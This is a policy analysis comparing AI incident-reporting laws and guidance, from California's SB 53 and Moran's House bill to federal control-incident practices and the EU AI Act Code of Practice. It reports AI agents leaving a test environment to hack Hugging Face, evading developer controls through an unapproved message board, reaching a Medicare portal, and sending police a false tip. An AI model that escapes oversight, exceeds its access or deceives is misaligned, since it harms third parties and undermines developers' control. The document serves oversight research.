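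The clause on catastrophic risk fits the agents' conduct better. They arguably carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which SB 53 lists as ways a catastrophe could arise. But the clause applies only if the risk has materialised, and the breach fell far short of the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The clause on loss of control describes the breach almost exactly. OpenAI's agents left the test environment they had been confined to and attacked a third party. But this clause, too, applies only if there is death or bodily injury.

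The remaining clause, on deception, is the only one that requires no harm. METR found that the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved, which supports the view that they got around its controls. But an agent can escape through a software flaw without deceiving anyone. The clause also exempts tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and OpenAI could argue that a hacking test is meant to provoke attempts to break through defences, although presumably not an attack on a real company. SB 53 also gives no way to measure the material increase in catastrophic risk that the clause requires. A cautious developer might have filed a report under this clause, but a reluctant one would have had several arguments for not filing.

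The injury requirement makes the duty to report depend on luck. If the same agents had escaped in the same way but entered a hospital's network, and a patient had been hurt when the computers went down, OpenAI would have had to report a loss of control. The failure inside the company and the lessons for other developers would have been the same. New York's RAISE Act copies the four definitions, so the Hugging Face breach would not have been reportable under it either, and its shorter deadline of 72 hours would not have applied.

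### Three clocks

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach quickly once it knew that its agents were responsible. News of two other incidents took far longer to reach the people affected.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, which administers the country's health and welfare payments. OpenAI notified Australia in September, 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga.

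On 18 July, a model that Anthropic was testing sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September, 72 days later by TechRadar's count, and told the department in early October. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that police criticised the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. Hoefer points out that a case like this involves several clocks. For a reporting rule, the important times are when the event happens, when the developer detects it, and when the developer reports it.

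The reporting deadlines in California and New York start when the developer discovers an incident, so neither limits how long discovery can take. Suppose that the false tip had been a reportable incident and that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 13 October, 87 days after the event. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 1 October, 75 days after the event and only 12 days before California's.

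Counting from discovery can also reward a company for noticing late. Suppose developer A reads its agents' logs every day and finds a reportable incident two days after it happens. A takes 16 days to investigate and file, missing the deadline by a day, and California receives the report on day 18. Developer B reads its logs every three months, finds a similar incident on day 75, and files on day 85. Only B has complied with the law, although A's report arrived 67 days sooner. B has also saved money on monitoring, and it will never have to report the incidents it fails to find.

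A legislature could remove this advantage by counting the deadline from the incident itself, but a company that discovered an incident after the deadline would then have broken the law before it could report, and would have a reason to keep quiet. It makes more sense to keep counting from discovery and regulate detection separately, by requiring developers to monitor their agents and by setting a maximum interval between reviews of the logs.

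Regulators would also need every report to give both the date of the incident and the date the developer discovered it. SB 53 requires the first but not the second. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill in the U.S. House, would require the date the developer discovered the information, but doesn't expressly require the date of the event. In the Medicare case, an Australian official can't tell from the 84-day figure alone whether OpenAI was slow to notice the breach or slow to disclose it, and these failures call for different remedies.

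With both dates, a regulator could compare how quickly companies detect their own incidents. But a developer that finds obvious incidents within a day and misses subtle ones entirely would still look fast. Reports from victims would help correct for this because a victim may know about an attack before the developer does, as the Hugging Face breach shows.

### The dispute over near misses

GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Two months before the breach, however, the Frontier Model Forum had argued in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that voluntary channels are generally better suited to near misses and other early warnings. The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

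The Forum bases its case on a distinction between sharing information and reporting incidents. Developers share information continuously and in several directions, for example by warning each other about a new way to defeat safeguards, whereas an incident report goes one way, to an authority. Since March 2025 the Forum's members have had a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. If discussing a near miss with other members could expose a company to a reporting duty, the Forum says, the company will rationally share less. It also warns that broad definitions produce so many reports that officials overlook the serious ones, and that vague definitions lead companies to report different things.

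The first of these arguments is strongest against a rule that requires a company to report an event only once it has shared information about it. If the event itself creates the duty, a company must report a near miss whether or not it tells its competitors. Keeping quiet in the industry group would then only lower its chance of being caught if it failed to report. Some companies would still want that, so the objection remains, but a legislature can weaken it by limiting what officials may do with near-miss reports.

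A regulator that left near misses to the voluntary channel would also have no assurance of hearing about them. In May 2026 the Forum's six members were sharing information with each other, and the Forum still hoped to explore appropriate sharing with governments. The Forum says that sharing led to concrete safety and security improvements in its first year, but gives no figures.

The months after the breach were a more direct test of voluntary disclosure, which did produce information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports Anthropic's statement that its Claude models had infiltrated three outside organisations. Meta also disclosed a breakout. In September, OpenAI announced its own reporting framework and six further incidents, according to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026). A TechRadar article counts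 roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. Its writer, who works for a security company, puts the number of incidents at over 80, but that count is his alone.

The companies' voluntary disclosures went further than a strict reading of SB 53 would have required. But they came in a cluster after Hugging Face had gone public, and some concerned events from months earlier. For instance, Anthropic disclosed in October that its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department between May and August. Some companies may not have looked for such incidents until a victim drew attention to them, and others may have known and said nothing. Either would be a reason not to rely on voluntary disclosure alone.

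The Forum's worry about volume is harder to answer. If companies reported 80 incidents over four months, an agency would receive 20 reports a month, which a small team could read. A hundred near misses for every incident would add 2,000 reports a month. Agents in a large training run may attempt thousands of forbidden actions that ordinary controls block, and a careless definition of a near miss would make each attempt reportable. The federal centre that would read these reports, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent head, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

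Moran's bill sensibly limits the number of near-miss reports. A near miss is reportable if serious harm was reasonably likely and only something unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it. Suppose an agent tries to send stolen passwords to an outside server. The company must report the attempt if it fails because the server is offline, but not if the company's network filter blocks it. This rule leaves out cases where two safeguards failed and a third barely worked, even though other developers might learn a great deal from them. Companies could report those cases as totals in a quarterly filing, with a short description of the worst few.

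GovAI's proposal has a different weakness. A near miss has no victim, so outsiders can rarely contradict a developer that doesn't report one. Most reports would come from companies with the best monitoring and the most candid staff, and those companies might then look like the most dangerous in the industry. GovAI addresses part of this problem by recommending that laws specify which data developers must preserve, require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and test safe harbours for companies that report early. Without such measures, a duty to report near misses would be very difficult to enforce.

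Including training and evaluation in a reporting rule is easier to defend. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it, so a model partway through training may not yet count as one, even though it can already act as an agent and reach the internet. A reporting rule could cover any model that a developer intends to train past the computation threshold, as the law's definition of a frontier developer already does.

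The Hugging Face breach, however, was a completed attack on a real company, not a near miss. California could have covered it by making unauthorised access to a third party's systems reportable, whether or not anyone was injured. That trigger would meet the Forum's demand for definitions "tied to concrete thresholds or harm categories". A legislature could therefore have accepted all the Forum's arguments about near misses and still required a report on this breach. Near-miss reporting matters for earlier warnings, such as an agent that reaches the edge of its test environment and is stopped by chance.

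### OpenAI's amendment and the bills in Congress

OpenAI's proposal takes roughly this narrower approach. On 21 August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger security throughout model development to stop models from getting around internal controls.

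The emphasis on monitoring is welcome because it addresses slow detection, which a reporting deadline doesn't. But the wording closely follows the accident that prompted it. It would cover the Hugging Face breach and probably the Medicare breach. It would not cover a false police tip, which bypasses nobody's security controls, or an agent that disabled its developer's monitoring but never touched an outside system, even though the latter might be a more serious warning than either breach. OpenAI published the request ten days before the legislature's end-of-August deadline for passing bills, so any amendment would probably have to wait for the legislature elected in November.

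Moran's bill is broader, and it predates the breach by about two weeks. A developer would have to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. Reportable activity includes a model's attempts to evade human oversight, deceive its evaluators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems, even if they cause no harm. The bill also covers attempts to steal model weights that have a credible prospect of success, and capabilities that could materially assist serious cyberattacks or the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

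The bill exempts behaviour that arises solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, but only if the model is not in production use and the behaviour isn't indicative of how it would act in deployment. To claim this exemption after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI would have had to argue that the test was meant to produce an attack on a real company, and that nothing similar could happen in deployment. This would have been difficult, so the bill would probably have required a report by 27 July, seven days after OpenAI identified its agents.

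Its breadth makes the Forum's objection about volume more serious. The clause on evading oversight sets no minimum severity, so a single transcript in which a model tries to mislead a tester could qualify, unless the exemption for evaluations applies. Under the clauses on capabilities, it's uncertain when the seven days would begin, because a model's ability to carry out an attack may become clear gradually over weeks of testing. The bill tells the Secretary to minimise ambiguity and undue burden, which leaves much of this to the guidelines.

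The Secretary must inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days of receiving any other report. Developers can file incomplete initial reports and supplement them later, which addresses the Forum's concern that short deadlines force companies to guess at causes. The Secretary could also inspect records, compel testimony and impose a penalty of up to $2 million for each day of a violation. A developer that concealed an incident for 30 days would risk a penalty of up to $60 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. In return, officials generally could not use the report itself to punish the developer for the incident, an arrangement similar to a safe harbour.

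LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) records that the bill was introduced on 25 June and referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. In late August, PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* still listed the bill as introduced. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. A rival House bill, Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has a 72-hour deadline. Three of its four triggers for a critical safety incident require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong.

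### Control incidents and the federal reporting process

The federal government defined these events before it required anyone to report them. On 16 October 2026, the national standards institute NIST, the intelligence agency NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.

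Under the guidance, a control incident occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody instructed it to do and thereby breaches the limits on its task or the safeguards that keep it under human oversight. The event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

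These definitions describe agent failures much better than SB 53 does, because they ask whether the agent escaped its operator's limits and leave the amount of harm to a separate severity score. They also include failures outside computer security. NIST, NSA and CISA give unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised communication with outsiders as examples. Applying the texts to four of the 2026 incidents gives roughly these results:

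| Incident | SB 53 | OpenAI's proposed amendment | Moran's bill | Federal guidance, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | No | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Access to the Medicare portal | No | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | No | No | Doubtful | Probably |
| 20 visa applications | No | No | Doubtful | Probably |

A company would still have some discretion under the federal definitions. It must decide whether an action was "significant" and whether an adversary caused it. Actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, do not count as uninstructed. This exclusion makes sense for studying why models misbehave by themselves. But a company could keep an incident out of the count by blaming a malicious web page, and only someone with the agent's logs could check that explanation.

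The TechRadar piece criticises this exclusion. Its claim that the guidance also neglects victims is overstated. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include notifying everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target, and sharing timelines and transcripts with their security staff. They also call for tamper-resistant logs detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did. After making any legally required reports, a company should voluntarily send information about control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and to a centre at the NSA. Near-miss reporting is thus voluntary, as the Forum wanted, but the reports go to the government.

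MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to adapt its general incident-response advice for AI and to examine what information companies should share and report.

A separate cybersecurity rule could eventually help check developers' accounts. Once the rule takes effect, a 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred. If an AI agent attacked a power company, the government would hear from the company even if the developer didn't report the attack. But the rule was still under White House review on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*, and many potential victims of AI agents are not critical infrastructure.

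Whether AI incident reporting becomes mandatory at the federal level now depends partly on the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump announced the task force on 4 October. After Anthropic's disclosures, it said that developers must immediately disclose incidents and move quickly to remedy harm. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

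This was still a demand, not a legal duty. On 17 October Clayton cited the visa applications as a reason the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. In November the task force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, although Emergent is a software vendor and not a strong source on White House policy.

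By early December, the companies' firmest new commitments concerned auditing. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, an article on the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reports that the companies had promised to create internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee to oversee those teams is due to meet by 31 January 2027. The task force has 120 days to give Trump its recommendations, so they are due in February.

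## The European Union: reporting rules drafted with the companies

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, sets out frontier developers' duties in a few lines. A voluntary Code of Practice explains what developers should do and file to fulfil them. Independent experts wrote the Code between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with comments from developers, academics, campaigners and governments. California lets each company write its own safety framework, whereas the EU invited companies to help write a common standard. The Code is therefore a good test of participatory design, in which regulated companies and other affected parties help choose and define what companies must report.

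### A short law and a long code

Article 53 of the Act requires companies that put general-purpose models on the European market to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on those models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, roughly meaning very capable models that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and has no revenue test. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents.

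Under Article 52, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan and budget for large training runs, so the Commission can learn about a model before it is finished. SB 53 requires no such notice.

On incidents, Article 55 only requires the developer to send "relevant information" "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It doesn't set a deadline in days or list what a report must contain. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) specifies both.

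A developer that signs the Code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, though Samwald and colleagues note that signing isn't conclusive evidence. The legal duties are the same for developers that don't sign, but they must show compliance another way.

### What a developer files

| Filing | Main contents | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | Risk tiers, safeguards for each tier, forecasts of when the developer's models will pass the highest tier reached so far, who is responsible | To the AI Office, unredacted, within five business days of internal approval; the developer reassesses it at least every 12 months |
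| Model Report | Justification for release, test methods and results, safeguards, available reports from outside evaluators | By the time the model goes on the market; for the developer's most capable models, updates at least every six months, with some exceptions |
| Initial incident report | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement, the developer's response, advice to the authorities | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
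| Intermediate incident report | Updates and any further information | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved |
| Final incident report | All of the above, a root cause analysis, and related patterns such as data on near misses | Within 60 days of resolution |

The framework resembles California's, but its risk tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. A promise of "appropriate expert input" would not be enough. The developer still decides where each tier begins and what it will do when a model reaches it.

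The Model Report goes much further than a Californian transparency report. The developer must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, how much margin for error it has allowed, and under what foreseeable conditions its reasoning would fail. It must also describe how it ran and scored each relevant test, and what access and resources the testers had. These details show the AI Office some conduct that would otherwise stay hidden, such as how much time the testers were given.

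For each relevant test, the report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These let officials check whether the test worked, but five samples can easily miss a fault. Suppose a software fault stopped the model from attempting 10% of the tasks, making it look less dangerous than it was. Five samples would include at least one faulty run only about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41), while fifty would include one more than 99% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it should probably do so routinely for tests that a release depends on.

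The Code is also stronger than SB 53 on internal use. A Model Report must describe how the developer has used the model, including to build or test other models, and how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months. But the Code requires the full risk assessment only before the model goes on the market. Until then, the developer can run lighter tests at trigger points it has chosen. A company can therefore use a model internally for months before it files its fullest report.

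The public sees much less than the AI Office. Developers publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. SB 53 is stricter about publication because it requires large developers to publish their frameworks.

### Deadlines that depend on the harm

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due |
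|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying out of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A developer has ten days to report a death, twice as long as it has to report a network breach. The shorter deadline for breaches is easier to understand if the purpose is to let officials limit further damage, because an intruder may still be inside the network. But a model that has contributed to one death may contribute to another, so ten days is hard to justify when both California and New York require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life.

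The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any harm in the table except a cybersecurity breach. A single serious injury is enough, whereas California's definition of a catastrophe requires 50 casualties. The Code adds cybersecurity breaches, which is sensible but legally awkward because the Code also gives the Act's definitions priority over its own wording. If thieves copied a model's weights and no further harm followed, the developer could argue that the theft wasn't a serious incident and that the five-day deadline didn't apply. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves open. The Commission has published a reporting template, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, but it only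 helps companies that have already decided to report.

Each deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a developer that discovers incidents slowly still gets more time. Under this rule, OpenAI would have owed a report on the Hugging Face breach by 25 July if the breach counted as serious. It had notified EU authorities by 18 September. The Code partly compensates for slow discovery by requiring developers to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media and research papers, and to tell users and other companies how to report them. Like SB 53, it requires developers to report the dates of the incident but not the date they discovered it.

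### Who wrote the Code

The AI Office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups. They could not have financial interests in the industry. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance. One vice-chair, Markus Anderljung, was first author on the 2023 paper that proposed mandatory disclosure for frontier AI.

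An opening consultation on the Code of Practice received 427 submissions. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, and received 354 responses. The AI Office published Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 19 December and received 336 responses. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaboration with hundreds of participants from industry, academia and civil society. The final Code came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after its legal deadline.

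The many participants did not necessarily have equal influence. Respondents had 27 days to comment on the second draft, over Christmas and New Year, and 19 days for the third. A company with a legal department can meet such deadlines much more easily than a small charity can. The chairs also held separate workshops for model developers. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that these workshops gave the companies privileged access. They said other participants could do little more in the large online meetings than submit questions and vote for the ones they wanted answered.

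The main defence of separate workshops is the problem of hidden expertise: developers know which measures are feasible and how a rule would work inside a company, and outsiders often don't. This is plausible, but the companies could use the same access to weaken the rules, so what they asked for and what changed both matter.

### What changed between the drafts

| Duty | Second draft, December 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 |
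|---|---|---|
| Incident deadline | "Without undue delay", with no number of days | 2 to 15 days |
| Keeping incident records | At least 12 months | At least five years |
| Near misses | Developers encouraged to report them | No separate report, but they can trigger an update to the Model Report |
| Model Report | Due at release; two weeks earlier encouraged | Due at release, with a possible delay of 15 business days |
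| Publication | Framework and Model Reports, or similar documents, with redactions | Summaries, where necessary |
| Performance indicators | Proposed for many measures | None |

The incident reporting duties became stricter in some ways. Respondents to the first draft supported the commitment to report serious incidents but wanted to know what counted as one and how to report it. The final Code clarifies much of this by setting deadlines and listing what a report must contain. The deadlines also make it easier for the AI Office to show that a report was late, so clarifying a rule at respondents' request need not weaken it.

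The rules on near misses moved in the opposite direction. The first draft's main commitment covered serious incidents, while a measure beneath it also discussed near misses. In the second draft, the chairs resolved this inconsistency by only encouraging developers to report near misses. The final Code requires a developer to update its Model Report if a near miss materially undermines its reasons for considering the model safe. The developer has a "reasonable" time to complete the update, then five business days after approving it to give the AI Office access. The AI Office could therefore learn of an alarming near miss months later, or never, if the developer decides that its reasoning still holds.

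According to the chairs' notes on the second draft, developers worried that having to submit a Model Report before release would imply that they needed permission, so the chairs made clear that the report was due only at release. Under the final Code, a developer can file the full report up to 15 business days late if it submits an interim report that justifies the release and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. Customers could then use a model for three weeks before officials see the full test results.

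Some objections drew on useful knowledge. The first draft would have required the Model Report to match what the company used internally for its decision. Some respondents warned that legal departments might then insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it, a danger that an official who had never worked in such a company could easily have missed. But a company that wanted to keep a frank internal assessment from the regulator would make the same argument. The chairs dropped the requirement and asked instead for the reasoning behind the decision.

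A regulator should usually demand stronger evidence for objections to disclosing information than for objections about how to measure it. When developers complained that there were no clear standards for estimating training computation, the chairs told them to follow best practice or official guidance where available. Developers still had to report the estimate, so the AI Office lost little. When developers complained that publishing Model Reports was too burdensome, the chairs allowed more redactions and let system cards serve as substitutes, which gave the public less information.

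The second draft proposed key performance indicators, many with numerical targets. For example, developers would define an unacceptable level for 100% of the risks they had identified, and outside assessors would receive access to released models within 30 days of a formal request. In the third draft, the chairs removed all the indicators and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes this as a shift from prescriptive rules towards results.

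Many of the indicators were poor. A developer could define an unacceptable level for every risk, set each level absurdly high and still score 100%. But the 30-day indicator was worth keeping, because an assessor who had waited 90 days could contradict a developer that claimed to have met it. The final Code requires "adequate" access and sets no time limit. It would have been better to remove the indicators that measured paperwork and keep the few that outsiders could verify.

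Companies didn't decide all these changes. Developers feared that a strict mandate for outside assessment before release would become an approval system in practice, while other respondents wanted mandatory testing. The chairs compromised by requiring outside assessment only under certain conditions. But the compromise depended on what each side asked for, so a company gains by asking for more than it expects to get.

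### Evidence from negotiated rules in the United States

Since the early 1980s, American agencies have used a more formal kind of participation called negotiated rulemaking. An agency convenes a committee of companies, public-interest groups and other affected parties, which tries to agree on a rule before the agency proposes it. Supporters expected faster rules and fewer lawsuits, because parties that have agreed to a rule should have less reason to challenge it.

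Cary Coglianese tested both claims in *Assessing Consensus* (1997), using rules from the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency's 12 completed negotiated rules took about 2.8 years on average, compared with about 3 years for its ordinary rules. Opponents challenged six of the 12 (50%) in court, compared with about 26% of the agency's significant rules. On these figures, negotiation saved little time and didn't reduce litigation.

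Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each had the ordinary 26% chance of being challenged, six or more of the 12 would be challenged about 6% of the time. The agency also chose which rules to negotiate, so these may have been unusually controversial or unusually suited to agreement. The result is stronger evidence that negotiation has no large benefits than that it does harm.

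Philip Harter, a lawyer who helped develop the procedure, replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000). He disputed how Coglianese had selected and timed the cases, and argued that most lawsuits against negotiated rules were too minor to upset what the parties had agreed. His point about lawsuits is reasonable, since a dispute over one technical clause is much less serious than an attempt to overturn a rule. But the comparison should include negotiations that failed or dragged on, because an agency has to choose the procedure before it knows how the talks will go.

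Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin found clearer benefits in 2000 when they interviewed participants in eight negotiated and six conventional rules at the same agency. Participants in the negotiated rules were more satisfied with the process and its result, and more likely to report that they had learned from it. If they did learn from it, that supports the case for participation as a way to share expertise. Satisfaction is weaker evidence, because companies would also be satisfied with a rule that required little of them.

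None of these studies measured whether negotiation made companies' reports more accurate, which is the most important question for AI. The procedures also differ, since an American committee seeks consensus, while the European chairs controlled the text and could overrule anyone. Companies had no vote in the European process, but the chairs needed them to sign the result, which gave them some bargaining power.

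### Information without a veto

Most leading developers signed the Code. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta refused, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Helping to draft the Code may have made companies more willing to comply, but signing also gives them an easier way to demonstrate compliance with a law that binds them anyway, so their signatures don't show how much the drafting process helped.

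The main danger is that the rules will require only what every company already does. Suppose a regulator wants to limit how long developers can go without reviewing their agents' logs, and five developers currently do so every 2, 4, 6, 20 and 45 days. If all five must agree, the limit will probably be 45 days, and none of them will have to improve. If the regulator collects these figures but chooses the limit itself, it can set it at 6 days, knowing that this is achievable because three developers already meet it. The other two would then have to review their logs more often.

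This example shows that companies can participate in two ways, by supplying information and by consenting to the rules. Nearly all the benefits come from the information, including workable definitions and warnings about side effects. Consent helps mainly when the regulator can't enforce a rule without the companies' cooperation. American nuclear regulators also worked with their industry on indicators, so even regulators with much more technical experience have found the industry's knowledge useful.

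The Code's vocabulary tends to favour current industry practice. It defines "best practice" as what developers of models with systemic risk accept as best at a given time. If one developer finds a better way to detect deception, the others don't have to adopt it as best practice until they accept it. The Code also requires frameworks and model evaluations to be at least "state of the art", which can be a more demanding standard. But someone has to judge what the state of the art is, and the companies have most of the relevant experience.

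A regulator can reduce these risks without giving up the companies' help. It could still hold separate workshops, but publish the changes companies requested and the evidence they offered, and give other participants enough time to respond. If a company claims a measure is impossible, the regulator could ask whether any competitor already does it. The chairs' explanations in the second draft were a good start, but the chairs usually attributed objections to "providers" or "respondents", so readers can't tell which company asked for what.

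### Fines and enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million. At the odds used in the earlier Californian example, the expected fine would be up to €90 million, compared with at most $100,000 in California, and even the largest developers would take that seriously.

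The Commission can fine a developer for breaching its duties, for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request, or for refusing access to a model. Reporting a serious incident may reveal that a developer's safeguards were inadequate. Samwald and colleagues state that an incident report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. This offers some reassurance but no safe harbour, because it doesn't promise a lower penalty to a company that reports its own failure.

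The Commission can also inspect models itself and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). California's authorities have no comparable powers. On 11 September, after the agent incidents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and says an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine (Help Net Security, 2026, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*).

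The AI Office began with formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents developers, so he had direct experience of the process. Mondaq describes one set of requests on safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

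Arab48 reported that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Arab48 links the replies to safety and security, but Mondaq's count refers to the copyright requests, so it's uncertain how many companies had to answer questions about safety. The Commission has not named the companies, and a request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. If a company's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

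Officials also have sources of information besides the developers. Help Net Security describes an anonymous channel for engineers, contractors, compliance staff and others with a professional connection to a developer, a wider group than California's covered employees. Companies that build products on someone else's model can file complaints about its developer. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent scientists supports the AI Office and that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is its lead scientific adviser. This expertise should make it harder for a company to win an argument merely by claiming that a measure is infeasible.

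The first requests could also help the Commission improve the Code. They covered outside evaluations and monitoring after release, where the Code mostly relies on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate". If the replies show how long outside evaluators wait for access at each company, the AI Office could propose a specific limit on that wait when it next reviews the Code. It would then be using information the companies had to provide under threat of a fine, instead of what they chose to mention in a workshop.

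## Three lists of indicators for AI developers

The final EU Code contains no performance indicators, so officials who want to compare developers have to extract comparable figures from long documents. Three lists give more guidance on what to ask for. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on the largest training runs. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed broader categories of information, with different readers for each. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The lists overlap less than one might expect, largely because they were written for different readers.

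### Notice before training begins

Commerce's proposal came from its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls and surveys industries that matter to national defence. The bureau was carrying out an executive order on AI that President Biden had issued in October 2023. Under the text in the Federal Register (2024), American companies and individuals would have had to notify the bureau every quarter if they were doing either of two things, or planned to within six months:

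- training a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that California later used
- acquiring or building a computing cluster with fast internal networking and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second

A cluster at that threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would complete 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real clusters run below their maximum, but the bureau would still have learned who had the hardware to train a frontier model, including companies that had not announced plans to train one.

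After each notice, the bureau would send the company questions to answer within 30 days. The questions had to cover at least four topics: training activities and their security; who holds the model's weights and how they protect them; the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws; and other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security.

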